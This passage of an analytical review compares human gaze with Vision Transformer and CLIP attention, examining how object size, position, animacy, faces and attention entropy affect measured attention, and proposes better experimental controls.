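$$\text{share} \propto A^{\,b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{density} \propto A^{\,b-1}$$

When *b* is 1, attention is proportional to area, so density is the same for all objects. When *b* is above 1, larger objects have both a higher share of attention and a higher density. When *b* is between 0 and 1, larger objects have a higher share but a lower density. The bus and the bird fit a *b* of about 0.77.

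### People look more at large things, but not in proportion

*A review of the findings and theories on surface size effects* (Peschel and Orquin, 2013) covers 19 eye-movement studies, most of which involved people leafing through magazines containing advertisements. In general, people were more likely to look at larger elements, and they looked at them sooner, more often and for longer.

In the studies in the review, attention grows more slowly than an advertisement's size, so *b* is below 1. If fixations landed at random, an advertisement covering 2 per cent of a page would get 2 per cent of them, and *b* would equal 1. In an early experiment with 30 people, half-page advertisements got 74 per cent as much viewing time as full-page ones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random fixations. They got about one and a half times as much per square inch, which corresponds to a *b* of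 roughly 0.43. In another experiment, 32 people searched the yellow pages for businesses. Larger advertisements drew more fixations, but small ones drew the most per square inch. Peschel and Orquin conclude that attention grows roughly with the logarithm of size, so each further enlargement adds less.

Large objects have the same advantage in photographs of everyday scenes. Nuthmann, Schütz and Einhäuser (2020), in *Salience-based object prioritization during active viewing of naturalistic scenes*, showed 42 young and 34 older adults 150 photographs for six seconds each, and occasionally asked whether a particular object had been present. They then modelled the probability that a viewer would fixate each of 1,032 annotated objects. The model used the logarithm of the object's area, its distance from the centre and its visual salience (how much it stands out in features such as colour and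 contrast) as separate predictors.

Size was by far the strongest of the three predictors. For young adults, an increase of one standard deviation in log area multiplied the odds of a fixation by about 2.8, which would raise an object's probability of being fixated from the average of 44 per cent to about 69 per cent. The same increase in salience multiplied the odds by about 1.5. The effect of size was even stronger in older adults. But Nuthmann and colleagues point out that even randomly generated eye movements would land on large objects more often, so this result alone doesn't show that people prefer them.

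*Gaze Behavior During Navigation and Visual Search of an Open-World Virtual Environment* reports a similar finding from a simulated world, where an object's surface area and the number of fixations on it had a rank correlation of 0.72. The paper treats this correlation as a nuisance to correct for, because a larger object is more likely to be in view wherever a person looks.

Knights used density, which removes the advantage of a larger area. In the 3,068 SALICON validation images that contained both small and large objects, people's average density was 0.37 on small objects and 0.34 on large ones. With so many images, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Cohen's *d*, here the average difference divided by its standard deviation across images, was 0.13. If the differences follow a normal curve, small objects had the higher density in about 55 per cent of the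 images.

These results are consistent with the research on advertisements. The smallest "large" object has nine times the area of the biggest "small" one, so at the average densities a large object gets at least eight times the share of attention. *b* is therefore at least 0.96, which is below 1 but much closer to it than the figure for magazine pages. One likely reason is that smoothing the human maps spreads attention from small objects onto their surroundings. The tasks and materials were also very different.

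People could fixate small objects more densely without being drawn to smallness. Nuthmann and colleagues found that the first fixation on an object tends to land near its centre, which suggests that people aim their eyes at objects and not just at areas of the picture. One fixation may be enough to identify a cup, and a bus 50 times as large may need only two or three. In the same experiment, young adults' first visit to an object lasted only about 6 per cent longer for each standard deviation increase in log area. Viewers who look from object to object will therefore leave more fixations per pixel on the small ones.

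Knights lists a preference for "small informationally dense objects" among people's robust and replicable biases. However, the two papers cited for it are brain-imaging studies of how people grasp objects, not where they look in photographs. The yellow-pages result more directly supports higher density on small things, but it does not establish a general psychological preference.

### The standard ViT barely distinguishes by size

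Before training on human gaze, the ViT-B/16 had an average density of 0.26 on small objects and 0.27 on large ones, a tendency Knights calls "anti-human". The unrounded difference was 0.007, with a *d* of −0.06, so large objects had the higher density in perhaps 52 per cent of images. The difference is statistically reliable but too small to notice when looking at the maps one at a time. After training on human gaze, the average density was higher on small objects.

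The model differs from people more in how much attention it gives objects of either size. Its attention densities on objects are about a third higher than the 0.199 of a uniform map, while people's are 71 to 86 per cent higher, so the model gives more weight than people do to the rest of the image. The gap is larger for small objects (0.11) than for large ones (0.07), which is why the difference between small and large objects has opposite signs for the model and for people.

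Both people and the ViT give large objects a much greater share of attention than small ones, many times greater, as any fairly even attention map would. Saying simply that people attend to small objects and the model attends to large ones would therefore be misleading.

### Large objects dominate CLIP's image representations

A stronger bias towards large objects appears in CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions. CLIP has an image encoder, often a ViT, and a text encoder. Each produces a list of numbers called an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) tested what these embeddings retain when an image contains several objects.

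ComCO is a dataset of about 190,000 images made in the 3D program Blender, each showing two to five objects. The 72 kinds of object, from toothbrushes to trains, came mainly from COCO's categories. In the images for the size experiments, one object was larger than the others, and its position varied so that its location alone couldn't bias the models toward it.

For each image with several objects, the researchers computed its embedding and found the most similar embedding among images that showed a single object. They then recorded which object the matching image showed. With four objects and no size bias, each would be the match about 25 per cent of the time. In the CLIP model trained on the LAION dataset, the large object was the match in 85 per cent of cases, and the three small ones in 6, 5 and 3 per cent. Across seven models, the large object was the match in 60 to 87 per cent of cases.

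The image embeddings still contained some information about the small objects. In a separate test, Abbasi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify each object from the embedding of the whole image. For four-object images and a model trained on LAION, these classifiers identified the large object every time and each small one in 18 to 20 per cent of cases. Random guessing among the 72 objects would be right about 1.4 per cent of the time.

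The effect was much weaker in real photographs from COCO. The same LAION model matched the largest object in 39 per cent of cases and the other three in 28, 18 and 14 per cent. The single-object images came from another dataset, so the test was not quite the same, but matching to the objects' names instead still gave only 45 per cent for the largest. The rendered images probably exaggerate the bias compared with ordinary scenes, where objects differ in many ways besides size.

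Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because a larger object covers more patches and so has more influence on the CLS token. They added up the attention weights from the CLS token to each object's patches in 8,000 images with one large and two small objects, and the large object received more attention on average.

This sum is an attention share, so it would favour the large object even if the CLS token gave every patch in the image the same weight. It therefore can't show whether the model gives large objects more attention per patch. The result is consistent with Knights's 0.27 against 0.26, but it would be equally consistent with the opposite difference.

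Share may still be the better measure for their purpose. If many patches from a bus and one patch from a bird feed into the same summary, the bus can dominate it even if the bird's patch has a higher weight than any single bus patch. Density is more useful for testing whether a model attends to small objects more than their area predicts. A model could show a human-like preference for small objects when measured by density and still lose most of the information about them.

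### Accuracy falls as the object shrinks

Object size can also be studied through a classifier's answers, without attention maps. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut the labelled object out of ImageNet photographs along its bounding box, the rectangle drawn around it, and used an image-editing model to fill the hole. They then pasted the object back at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner. The background was either the original or one from another photograph chosen at random.

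The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the object was in the centre. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, this ResNet-50 scored 76 per cent and the ViT-Base 82 per cent.

| Object size in pixels | Part of the image | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, random background | ViT-Base, own background | ViT-Base, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112×112 | 25% | 65.9 | 46.6 | 71.3 | 46.4 |
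| 84×84 | 14% | 56.5 | 28.4 | 63.7 | 28.6 |
| 56×56 | 6% | 38.6 | 8.7 | 44.8 | 7.2 |

With the object's own background, the ViT's accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points from the largest object size to the smallest, where it was 44.8%. On a random background, it fell by 39 points, to 7.2%. The object's pixels were the same in both conditions, so the 38-point gap at the smallest size must come from the background. The classifier relies more on an object's usual surroundings as the object gets smaller.

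Moving the object to the corner had a smaller effect. When the object was on its own background, the ViT's accuracy fell from 71.3 to 70.5 per cent for the largest objects and from 44.8 to 39.4 per cent for the smallest.

A small object loses detail as well as area, so some of the decline would occur even if the model attended directly to it. The experiment also offers little evidence that attention weights in particular caused the decline, because the ResNet-50, a CNN that has none, declined in almost the same way as the ViT.

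Training data are a more likely cause. Fatima and colleagues estimate that the labelled objects fill about half of an ImageNet image on average, and most of them are near the centre. Such photographs include few examples of small objects on unhelpful backgrounds. When they trained a ResNet-50 further on equal numbers of images from all their combinations of size, position and background, its accuracy on the smallest centred objects with random backgrounds rose from about 12 to 55 per cent. This ResNet-50's initial training used a better recipe than that of the one in the table. The architecture had not changed, so it can't have been the main obstacle.

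Objects in COCO are usually much smaller relative to the image than objects in ImageNet. Singh and Davis (2018), in *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection*, give the median scale of an object relative to its image as 0.554 in ImageNet and 0.106 in COCO. Scale here is a length, so the typical COCO object covers about 1 per cent of its image. When Knights measured the attention of an ImageNet classifier on COCO photographs, most of the objects were much smaller than those it had learned to classify. This could contribute to its slight preference for large objects, though nobody has tested that directly.

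### "Small" means smaller than a patch

Knights adopted COCO's size categories. Small objects cover up to 1,024 square pixels, medium ones up to 9,216 (96×96), and large ones more than that. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists the same limits among COCO's scoring rules for object detectors, programs that locate and name the objects in an image. The limits separate easy cases from hard ones for these programs and have no particular connection with human vision or a ViT's patches.

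Resizing a typical COCO photograph of 640×480 pixels to 224×224 divides every area by about 6.1:

| | In the original photograph | After resizing | Part of the image | In 16×16 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit of "small" | 1,024 | 167 | 0.3% | 0.65 |
| Lower limit of "large" | 9,216 | 1,505 | 3% | 5.9 |

Even the largest objects classed as small cover only about two-thirds of a patch, and many are far smaller. Singh and Davis report that the smallest tenth of COCO's objects have a relative scale of 0.024 or less. An object at that limit covers about 29 pixels after resizing, or a ninth of a patch.

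A fork that covers a ninth of a patch has no value of its own in the ViT's rollout map. Its density is that of the whole patch, which is mostly table. The human map has a similar limit because its smoothing is wider than the fork. For small objects, both measurements mostly describe how much attention goes to the surrounding area. If people look at a face, an earring-sized object beside it will get a high density even if nobody looked at it.

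The classifier may also be unable to recognize such small objects. Chickering, Li and Chen (2025), in *QLIP*, illustrate this with three photographs of an elephant at different distances. In the most distant one, the elephant is a pixelated blob that fits into a single patch, and they think a classifier is unlikely to tell it from a horse or a buffalo. They argue that CLIP's image encoder works best at the middle scale common in its training. Higher attention density on such a blob would not necessarily mean that the model was attending to it as an elephant.

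The "large" category has the opposite problem of being very broad. It begins at 3 per cent of a typical image, the size of a square 39 pixels wide after resizing, and extends to objects that fill the frame. All three sizes in *Corner Cases* would count as large, including the 56×56 objects on which the classifiers performed poorly. That experiment therefore shows a steep decline in performance within Knights's "large" category, which a comparison of two averages can't detect. The comparison also leaves out the medium category, between 0.3 and 3 per cent.

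### Position, overlap and category

Dividing attention by area corrects for how many pixels an object has, but not for where those pixels are. For example, a map might give half of its attention to the middle quarter of the image and half to the rest, whatever the photograph shows. If density is 0.40 in the middle, it is 0.13 outside, and a large object that lies half in each region has a density of 0.27. Small objects tend to lie in one region or the other. They also average 0.27 if 50 per cent of them are in the middle, but 0.26 if only 47 per cent are. In the second case, the map shows the same small preference for large objects as the standard ViT, even though it does not respond to size.

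*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) found that the CLS token's attention in the last layer of CLIP models was excessively concentrated on the central region, a bias that could matter here. In one example, this attention went mainly to a table, while the vectors of other patches still drew on a bottle and a socket away from the centre. The network had information about these smaller objects, but it was lost in the CLS token's summary of the image. Because the objects were both smaller and off-centre, the example alone can't separate the effect of size from that of position. The evidence also comes from only one layer of CLIP, whereas rollout combines all 12.

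*The visual environment and attention in decision making* (Orquin, Lahm and Stojić, 2021) combined 122 results on people's eye movements during decisions. The average correlation with attention was 0.43 for a central position, 0.35 for surface size and 0.13 for salience. Position therefore matters at least as much as size when people choose between options.

In their earlier review, Peschel and Orquin proposed a formula that combines the two. An object's demand for attention is its size multiplied by 0.833 for every degree of visual angle between it and the centre, divided by the total for all objects in view:

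$$\text{demand}_i = \frac{S_i \times 0.833^{\,D_i}}{\sum_j S_j \times 0.833^{\,D_j}}$$

The formula weights an object's size by its distance from the centre, so an object four degrees away counts for about half as much as an equally large one in the middle. When 123 people looked at 198 food packages, the formula's correlation with the number of fixations was 0.59, compared with 0.56 for size alone and −0.37 for distance from the centre. The improvement over size alone is modest, but the balance between size and distance may be different in photographs, because food packages follow their own conventions about where to put a brand name or a label.

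Overlapping objects can also distort the measurement. For example, a phone in someone's hand may lie inside the person's outline. To assign each pixel to one object, Knights describes a "painter's algorithm", which draws the largest outline first and then paints smaller ones over it. This assumes that the smaller object is in front, which is usually true. The person loses so few pixels that their attention density hardly changes, but the phone gets all the attention in the area it covers. If the person's average density is 0.40 but the area around the hands and face has 0.60, the phone scores about 0.60. Small objects can therefore appear to be favoured simply because people hold them.

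Object size also varies with category. COCO's small objects include many forks, ties and sports balls, as well as distant people, while beds, buses and dining tables are often large. If viewers look at the food and not at the table, density will favour small objects, but this may be because food is more interesting than tables. Comparing objects within one photograph does not solve this, because the food and the table appear together. Averaging can add to the problem because each image's figure for small objects is the mean over all of them, so a single interesting object may count for little beside a shelf of 20 books.

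These confounds need not affect people and the model in the same direction. People may favour the small phone because of the face behind it, while the ViT may give less weight to small objects near the edge. The opposite signs would then be weak evidence of how either responds to size.

### What a better design would vary

The cleanest test would show the same object at different sizes in otherwise similar images. ComCO comes close, since a toaster can be the large object in one image and a small one in another. Researchers could record people's gaze on these images and compute the model's density as well as its share. They would need to vary size and distance from the centre independently, and include sizes on both sides of COCO's limits. Rendered scenes are rather artificial, though, and CLIP's results on ComCO differ from its results on real photographs, so the findings may not fully carry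 over.

For real photographs, the statistical model of Nuthmann and colleagues is a good starting point. It estimates the effects of size, position and salience together, and allows for some scenes and some objects attracting more fixations than others. A similar regression could replace Knights's comparison of two averages, with the logarithm of share as the outcome and the logarithm of area as one of the predictors. The slope for log area would be the exponent *b*, estimated separately for people and for the classifier. The regression would use every object, including the medium ones, and would not need a cutoff between small and large.

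A simple control for position would be to move each object's outline to another place at the same distance from the centre and measure the density there. The difference between the two places would show how much attention the object attracts beyond the effect of its position. For the human data, researchers could also count unsmoothed fixations inside each outline, so that smoothing doesn't spread attention from one object to its neighbours. They would still have to allow for errors in the recorded positions, especially those recorded with a mouse cursor.

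Experiments should also vary the patch size. *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) compared ViTs on medical images and found that the last layer's attention maps were focused and detailed with patches 2 pixels wide, but nearly uniform with patches 28 pixels wide. The example maps came from images that only the small-patch model had classified correctly, so they probably overstate the contrast, but they still suggest that patch size can affect how selective a map looks. If the preference for large objects disappeared when a ViT had smaller patches, or when the same photograph was enlarged to cover more patches, the coarse patch grid would be the likely cause. If the preference stayed the same, the model's training would be a more likely cause.

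## Animacy

People give animals and other people more attention per unit of area than they give objects in the same photograph. The standard ViT has a weaker preference in the same direction, and training on human gaze strengthens it. But factors other than animacy could produce this preference. Animals and people have faces and are often the main subject of a photograph, and animals make up a large share of the ImageNet classes.

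### Measuring the preference

Knights divided COCO's object categories into animate and inanimate. Eleven are animate: people, birds, cats, dogs, horses, sheep, cows, elephants, bears, zebras and giraffes. All except the birds are mammals, and COCO has no categories for fish, reptiles or insects. Anything that COCO's annotators did not outline, such as trees and walls, counts as background and is excluded from the comparison.

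Five kinds of object fit neither group well. Televisions, laptops and mobile phones may show people or animals on their screens, teddy bears look like animals, and potted plants are alive but don't act. Knights dropped every image that contained one of these, because a face on a television, for example, could affect attention to everything else in the room. This is a reasonable precaution, but it removes many living rooms and offices, so the remaining photographs probably lean towards streets, sports and fields, where a person or an animal is more often the main subject. It also removes the teddy bears, which would have helped test whether looking like an animal is enough to attract attention.

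Where outlines overlap, the pixels go to the smaller object, as in the size analysis. A tie on someone's chest or a sandwich at their mouth therefore counts as inanimate, even if viewers are looking at the person's face. This probably makes the measured preference for people too small.

Knights then computed one attention density for all the animate pixels in an image and another for all the inanimate pixels, whereas the size analysis had averaged the densities of separate objects. The choice can change the result. Suppose a photograph shows a cat with a density of 0.40, a table that covers 9,000 pixels with a density of 0.25, and a cup that covers 100 pixels with a density of 0.60. Pooling the pixels gives the inanimate objects a density of 0.25, because the table has most of the pixels, so the photograph shows a preference for the cat. Averaging the two objects gives 0.43, and the preference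 disappears. Pooling favours whichever group has fewer large objects that receive little attention, and COCO's inanimate categories include beds, sofas and dining tables.

Of SALICON's 5,000 validation images, 2,619 passed the exclusions and contained both animate and inanimate objects. Comparing the animate and inanimate densities within each image controls for differences between images, but not for differences within an image, such as which objects are in the middle.

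In photographs that contain both people and objects, the people are often holding the objects. *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding* (2025) notes that observers tend to follow the gaze and anticipated actions of the people in a picture, and argues that they also look at whatever is critical to understanding the scene. If a viewer looks at a kite partly because a child is pulling its string, that look still counts toward the inanimate total.

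### People and the ViT before gaze training

The last column of the table assumes that the differences between images follow a normal curve.

| | Animate density | Inanimate density | Difference | Cohen's *d* | Images with higher animate density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.077 | 0.29 | about 61% |
| Standard ViT | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.021 | 0.16 | about 56% |

The ViT comes closer to people on *d*, which describes how consistently animate things get extra attention, than on the raw difference, which describes how much extra attention they get. Its *d* is more than half the human value, while its raw difference is about a quarter. The ViT's maps are flatter, which lowers the raw difference more than *d*.

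The human preference for animate things is smaller than one might expect. In about 40% of images, participants gave the objects a higher density than the people and animals. The overlap rule and the smoothing of the human maps probably explain some of this. The use of a mouse may also contribute, since it tends to understate attention to faces.

An earlier study used almost the same measure with real eye movements. Yun, Peng and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring the role of gaze behavior and object detection in scene understanding*, divided the share of fixations inside an object's bounding box by the box's share of the image:

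$$NF = \frac{\text{fixations in box} \,/\, \text{fixations in image}}{\text{area of box} \,/\, \text{area of image}}$$

A value of 1 means the object gets as many fixations as expected from its area alone. Dividing Knights's densities by 0.199, the density of a uniform map, puts them on the same scale, where people score about 2.3 for animate things and 1.9 for inanimate ones. The two measures still differ in one respect. Unlike an outline, a box around a giraffe includes a lot of sky, which lowers the giraffe's score.

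Yun and colleagues showed 1,000 photographs to three people, who expected a memory test. Relative to the area each object covered, the viewers looked more at people and animals than at tables, chairs and potted plants, but they also favoured aeroplanes and boats. Eight other people viewed 104 scenes, which were more cluttered, to describe them. They looked a lot at people, and also at ovens, at boxes and at televisions that were switched on. Their attention to televisions supports the decision to exclude screens. The first group's preference for aeroplanes and boats suggests that people may look at animals partly because the animal is the subject of the photograph.

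Yun and colleagues also report the overall probability that viewers fixated an object when it was present as 0.636 for animate categories and 0.495 for inanimate ones. These probabilities are not corrected for area, so they are not comparable with the densities of 0.45 and 0.37.

Their results for sheep point to another problem with pooling. Viewers fixated at least one sheep in 97 per cent of the images that contained any, but only 45 per cent of the individual sheep. One or two looks are enough to recognise a flock, but in a pooled density the sheep that viewers skipped would count as a lack of interest in animals.

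### The animate monitoring hypothesis

Knights takes the idea of an evolved priority for living things from *Category-specific attention for animals reflects ancestral priorities, not expertise* (New, Cosmides and Tooby, 2007). Under their animate monitoring hypothesis, human attention includes mechanisms that evolved to keep checking on people and animals, whatever a person is currently trying to do. For hunter-gatherers, an animal could be a predator or a meal, and another person could be a friend or an enemy. Animals and people can also change what they are doing in a fraction of a second, so they need to be checked more often than trees or rocks.

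New and colleagues tested this with a change-detection task. A photograph of a natural scene appeared for a quarter of a second, followed by a blank screen for the same time, then the same photograph with one object removed or flipped, then another blank. The sequence repeated until the participant decided whether anything was changing. The blanks hide the flicker that would otherwise reveal the change, so people often take several seconds to find it. They should find it sooner if they were already attending to the object.

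In the first experiment, 30 students found changes to people and animals in 3.0 seconds on average, and changes to plants and man-made objects in 4.8 seconds. They found 90 per cent of the animate changes and 65 per cent of the inanimate ones. A later experiment tested vehicles, because modern people have to watch them far more carefully than they watch elephants. Participants still detected only 64 per cent of changes to vehicles, compared with 91 per cent for people and animals, and took about a second longer to notice them. New and colleagues concluded that people and animals get priority in attention because of evolution, not experience.

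They also tried to rule out low-level features such as contrast and colour as the explanation. Turning a photograph upside down preserves these features but makes its contents harder to recognise, and blurring preserves some of them. Both manipulations removed the animals' speed advantage in the original set of scenes, as one would expect if the advantage depended on recognising the animals.

### Swapping animals for objects

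New and colleagues used different photographs for animals and artefacts. Hagen and Laeng (2016), in *The Change Detection Advantage for Animals*, tested whether this mattered by replacing each of the 24 animals in those photographs with an artefact in the same place, such as a pram where there had been a dog.

With the original images, online participants found changes to animals in 2.66 seconds and changes to artefacts in 4.24 seconds. When artefacts took the animals' places, participants found the changes in 2.72 seconds. Nearly all of the advantage therefore came from the scenes and the positions within them. The data are compatible with a remaining advantage for animals of perhaps a third of a second, but not with one close to the original 1.6 seconds.

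Raters judged that the new artefacts fitted the scenes less well than the animals had, so a pram in an alley, for example, may stand out because it is slightly out of place. But participants did not find even the artefacts that raters thought fitted well significantly more slowly than the animals. In a separate experiment, participants searched artificial scenes of about 20 animals and objects on a lawn. They found the animals faster in one version, but the objects faster when Hagen and Laeng swapped each target animal for a matched object and vice versa.

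Hagen and Laeng also repeated the upside-down and blurred conditions with the larger set of images, and the animals kept their advantage. This suggests that low-level features or the layout of the scenes contributed to that advantage. The study did not test changes to people, and it could not put animals in the artefacts' original places because many of those were on rooftops or walls.

The same problem affects work that reuses the photographs. In *Early Attention to Animacy* (Hofrichter, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2021), 11-month-old infants noticed the disappearance of a person or an animal in 28 per cent of trials and of an object in 14 per cent. This could be evidence that the priority develops early, but the study's eight scenes came from the original set, and it did not control for where the objects were.

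Knights did not compare different scenes, but the person and the bench in one photograph are still in different places, and the photographer probably chose a position that made the person easy to see. The swapping experiment shows that such differences can be large enough to explain an apparent effect of animacy.

### Which animals count

Loucks, Reise and colleagues (2023), in *Animate monitoring is not uniform*, asked 53 students to find a given animal or object among four pictures. The students found mammals faster than objects, but took about as long to find objects as other animals, such as a crab, a gecko or a puffin. If evolution gave people a general mechanism for monitoring animals, the students should have found these other animals faster than objects too.

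In a different task, participants looked for a colour word among four words, and on one trial an unexpected drawing appeared in the middle. They noticed it 57 per cent of the time when it showed a mammal, 35 per cent when it showed an insect and 22 per cent when it showed an object. In a further experiment, the rates were 56 per cent for birds and 51 per cent for reptiles and amphibians, about the same as for mammals. So the advantage of mammals over birds and reptiles depends on the task, while insects do worse than mammals in both. Loucks and colleagues suggest that people may prioritise creatures that seem able to notice and react to them.

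It is also unclear whether animals attract attention or are just easier to identify once people attend to them. In *Animals Do Not Induce or Reduce Attentional Blinking* (2017), people watching a rapid stream of pictures reported animals more accurately than other things. But animals did not affect the attentional blink, a brief period after spotting one item when people tend to miss the next. These results fit better with animals being easier to perceive or remember once attended to than with animals attracting attention.

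In COCO, "animate" in practice means people, large or familiar mammals, and birds. A preference for these categories, whether in people or in a ViT, is not evidence of a preference for animals in general.

### Faces, bodies and appearance

Much of the human preference may be for faces. Broda and de Haas (2022), in *Individual differences in looking at persons in scenes*, outlined the body parts of 1,136 people in 700 photographs and analysed where 103 viewers looked. For each part, they divided its share of the time spent looking at people by its share of the person's area, so chance would give a ratio of 1.

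| Part of the person | Looking time relative to area |
|---|---|
| Inner face | 9.8 |
| Whole head | 3.2 |
| Hands | 2.7 |
| Torso | 1.2 |
| Arms | 1.0 |
| Legs | 0.4 |

The inner face took up about 6 per cent of a person's area and got 58 per cent of the looking time. The remaining 94 per cent therefore got less than half the person's average density of looking time. If the same ratio held for Knights's human figure of 0.45, everything except the face would score about 0.20, which is the level of a uniform map and far below the 0.37 for inanimate objects.

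This calculation is rough. Broda and de Haas counted fixations just outside a face as being on it, and Knights's figure includes animals and smoothed mouse data, so the true value is probably higher. But it is quite possible that people give human bodies no more attention per pixel than they give objects, and that the whole preference for people comes from their faces. Yun and colleagues found a similar pattern for animals: fixations on horses and birds clustered on the face.

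Borovska and de Haas (2023), in *Faces in scenes attract rapid saccades*, directly tested whether animacy explains people's saccades to faces (the quick jumps of the eyes between fixations), using 101 of the same viewers and the same photographs. Saccades to faces had a higher peak speed than saccades to objects and followed shorter fixations, after allowing for distance, target size, visual salience and other factors. If animacy were responsible, saccades to bodies should show the same effects, but they were no faster than saccades to objects and followed slightly longer fixations. This suggests that the visual system treats faces differently from other parts of living things, though these results don't show how much people look at bodies.

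Animals also look alike in ways unrelated to having a mind. *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex* (Thorat, Proklova and Peelen, 2019) separated an animal's looks from its perceived agency, meaning how far people think it has thoughts and feelings. A dolphin and a trout have similar shapes, but people credit the dolphin with much more of a mind. The researchers chose 12 animals for which the two properties were almost uncorrelated and scanned the brains of 17 people looking at them. Both properties independently predicted how strongly an area of the visual cortex represented an animal as animate.

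Thorat and colleagues measured visual appearance partly with a CNN. They trained a simple classifier on the network's last layer to separate animals from objects, and recorded how far on the animal side each picture fell. A network trained only to label photographs therefore has enough information to separate animals from objects by appearance. The agency scores had to come from human ratings. If a ViT gives animals extra attention, appearance is a simpler explanation than agency.

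### Evidence from other networks

van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the gaze of 45 people with Grad-CAM maps from three CNNs. The 420 test images covered six animate categories (human, dog, cat, bird, fish, snake) and six inanimate ones (car, train, house, bed, flower, ball). One network was a ResNet18 that had already learned from ImageNet. The other two, another ResNet18 and a network called vNet, started from scratch. In vNet, the area of the image to which a filter responds grows from layer to layer roughly as it does in the human visual system.

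The researchers divided each image into 16 blocks and checked whether people's average fixation in the first 150 milliseconds fell in the same block as the peak of the network's map. Agreement was 17 per cent for vNet and 12 per cent for the ResNet18 trained from scratch, compared with 6 per cent expected by chance. Agreement was generally higher for animate images, and for vNet it was especially high for humans and dogs.

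People and the network picked the same part of the picture more often when it showed a dog. This does not mean that the networks preferred animals, because most of the images showed a single dominant object, so there was usually nothing inanimate for an animal to compete with. Faces are an obvious possible explanation for the higher agreement. Position is another, because people's early fixations and vNet's peaks were both mostly in the central blocks.

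The study does rule out two other explanations for the networks trained from scratch. Their training set had equal numbers of images from every category, half of them animate, so an excess of animals in training cannot explain their results. Better recognition of animals cannot explain them either, because both networks were less accurate on animate images than on inanimate ones (68 against 85 per cent for vNet).

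*Ventral Stream Responses to Inanimate Objects are Equally Aligned with AlexNet (2012)* (Torres Diaz and Alvarez, 2025) does not support another claim for which Knights cites it, that ViTs match human vision less well than AlexNet "at least in terms of a preference for animacy", because the study used only inanimate objects. Ten people had their brains scanned while they looked at 72 objects on white backgrounds. For every pair of objects, Torres Diaz and Alvarez calculated how different the brain's responses were and how different a network's internal responses were, then correlated the two sets of differences. AlexNet matched the brain at least as well as the newer networks did, including ViTs.

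The experiment included no animate images, so it couldn't measure a preference for animacy, and it did not use attention maps. Torres Diaz and Alvarez contrast their result with earlier work on both animate and inanimate images, in which AlexNet did not have the advantage. Their finding is about how networks represent differences among objects. It is still unknown whether newer architectures have a weaker animacy bias than older ones.

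### Why a classifier might favour animals

Training could reward a classifier for attending to animals, even though it doesn't need to avoid predators. About 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are animals, including more than 100 breeds of dog. A network needs details of the ears, muzzle and coat to tell two breeds of terrier apart, but may need less detail to recognise a dining table. Training could therefore lead the ViT to pass more information from animal-like patches to the CLS token.

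If this explanation is right, the ViT should favour animals more than people, because only a handful of the 1,000 categories are kinds of people, such as "scuba diver". Knights reports only a combined figure for animals and people, in which people must weigh heavily because they are by far the most common thing in COCO. Calculating a separate figure for each would test the prediction without new data. The prediction is less certain if the model was first trained on the larger version of ImageNet, which has about 21,000 categories and many more kinds of people.

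Labels are probably not the whole explanation, because Yamamoto and colleagues found attention heads that focused on faces in ViTs trained without labels. Those ViTs were still trained on ImageNet's photographs, though, so the number of animal pictures could matter even if the number of animal categories does not.

The ViT's preference is also small enough that position alone could produce it. A fixed map like the one in the size example puts half of its attention on the middle quarter of every image. If 73 per cent of animate pixels and 65 per cent of inanimate pixels lay in that quarter, the map would show a difference of 0.021, the same as the ViT's. The gap would have to be 29 percentage points, instead of eight, to reproduce the human difference of 0.077. Position alone is therefore a more plausible explanation for the model than for people, although human maps may be more concentrated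 on the middle than this one.

Different controls would separate these explanations:

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the photograph | Replace the animal with an object of the same size in the same place | Density there hardly changes |
| Faces | Measure faces and bodies separately | Bodies get no more than objects do |
| Training categories | Retrain the ViT with few or no animal categories | The preference shrinks, mostly for animals |
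| Low-level features | Blur the image until the model can no longer recognise the animal | The preference remains |
| Animal-like appearance | Include teddy bears, toys and statues | They get as much attention as real animals |

The first control is easier to run on a model than on people. Hagen and Laeng needed a separate group of participants for each version of a scene, because people who have found a change once remember where it was. A ViT doesn't remember earlier images, so researchers can give it both versions of every scene and compare the attention maps directly. They could also put the animal in the object's place in scenes where it would look plausible. If the animal drew more attention than the object in both places, position could not explain the difference, and the other controls would be worth the greater effort.

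## Attention entropy

Knights found a much larger gap between people and the standard ViT in attention entropy than in object size or animacy. People's attention was more concentrated, while the model's was spread almost evenly over the image. But entropy depends heavily on how researchers process the attention maps, and it does not show where attention falls.

### From bits to effective area

A map's entropy *H*, the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over its cells, translates into two more readable numbers, an effective number of cells and a normalised entropy, where *N* is the number of cells in the map:

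$$N_{\text{eff}} = 2^H \qquad\qquad H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{H}{\log_2 N}$$

If a map has four cells that hold 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 of the attention, they contribute 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375 bits. The entropy is therefore 1.75 bits. Two to the power of 1.75 is about 3.4, so the attention is as spread out as if it were divided equally among 3.4 cells.

| Attention in the four cells | Entropy (bits) | Effective cells | Normalised entropy |
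|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.75 | 3.4 | 0.88 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.36 | 2.6 | 0.68 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

Normalised entropy runs from 0 to 1, but the fraction of the image that a given value represents depends on the grid size. On a grid of 196 patches, a value of 0.5 corresponds to 14 effective patches, or 7 per cent of the image. On a grid of 50,176 pixels, the same value corresponds to 224 effective pixels, or less than half a per cent.

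A map of 224×224 pixels has a maximum entropy of 15.61 bits. Each bit below this halves the effective area, so maps with entropies of 15.6 and 14.6 bits differ by a factor of two in effective area, even though the numbers look similar.

### People and the standard ViT

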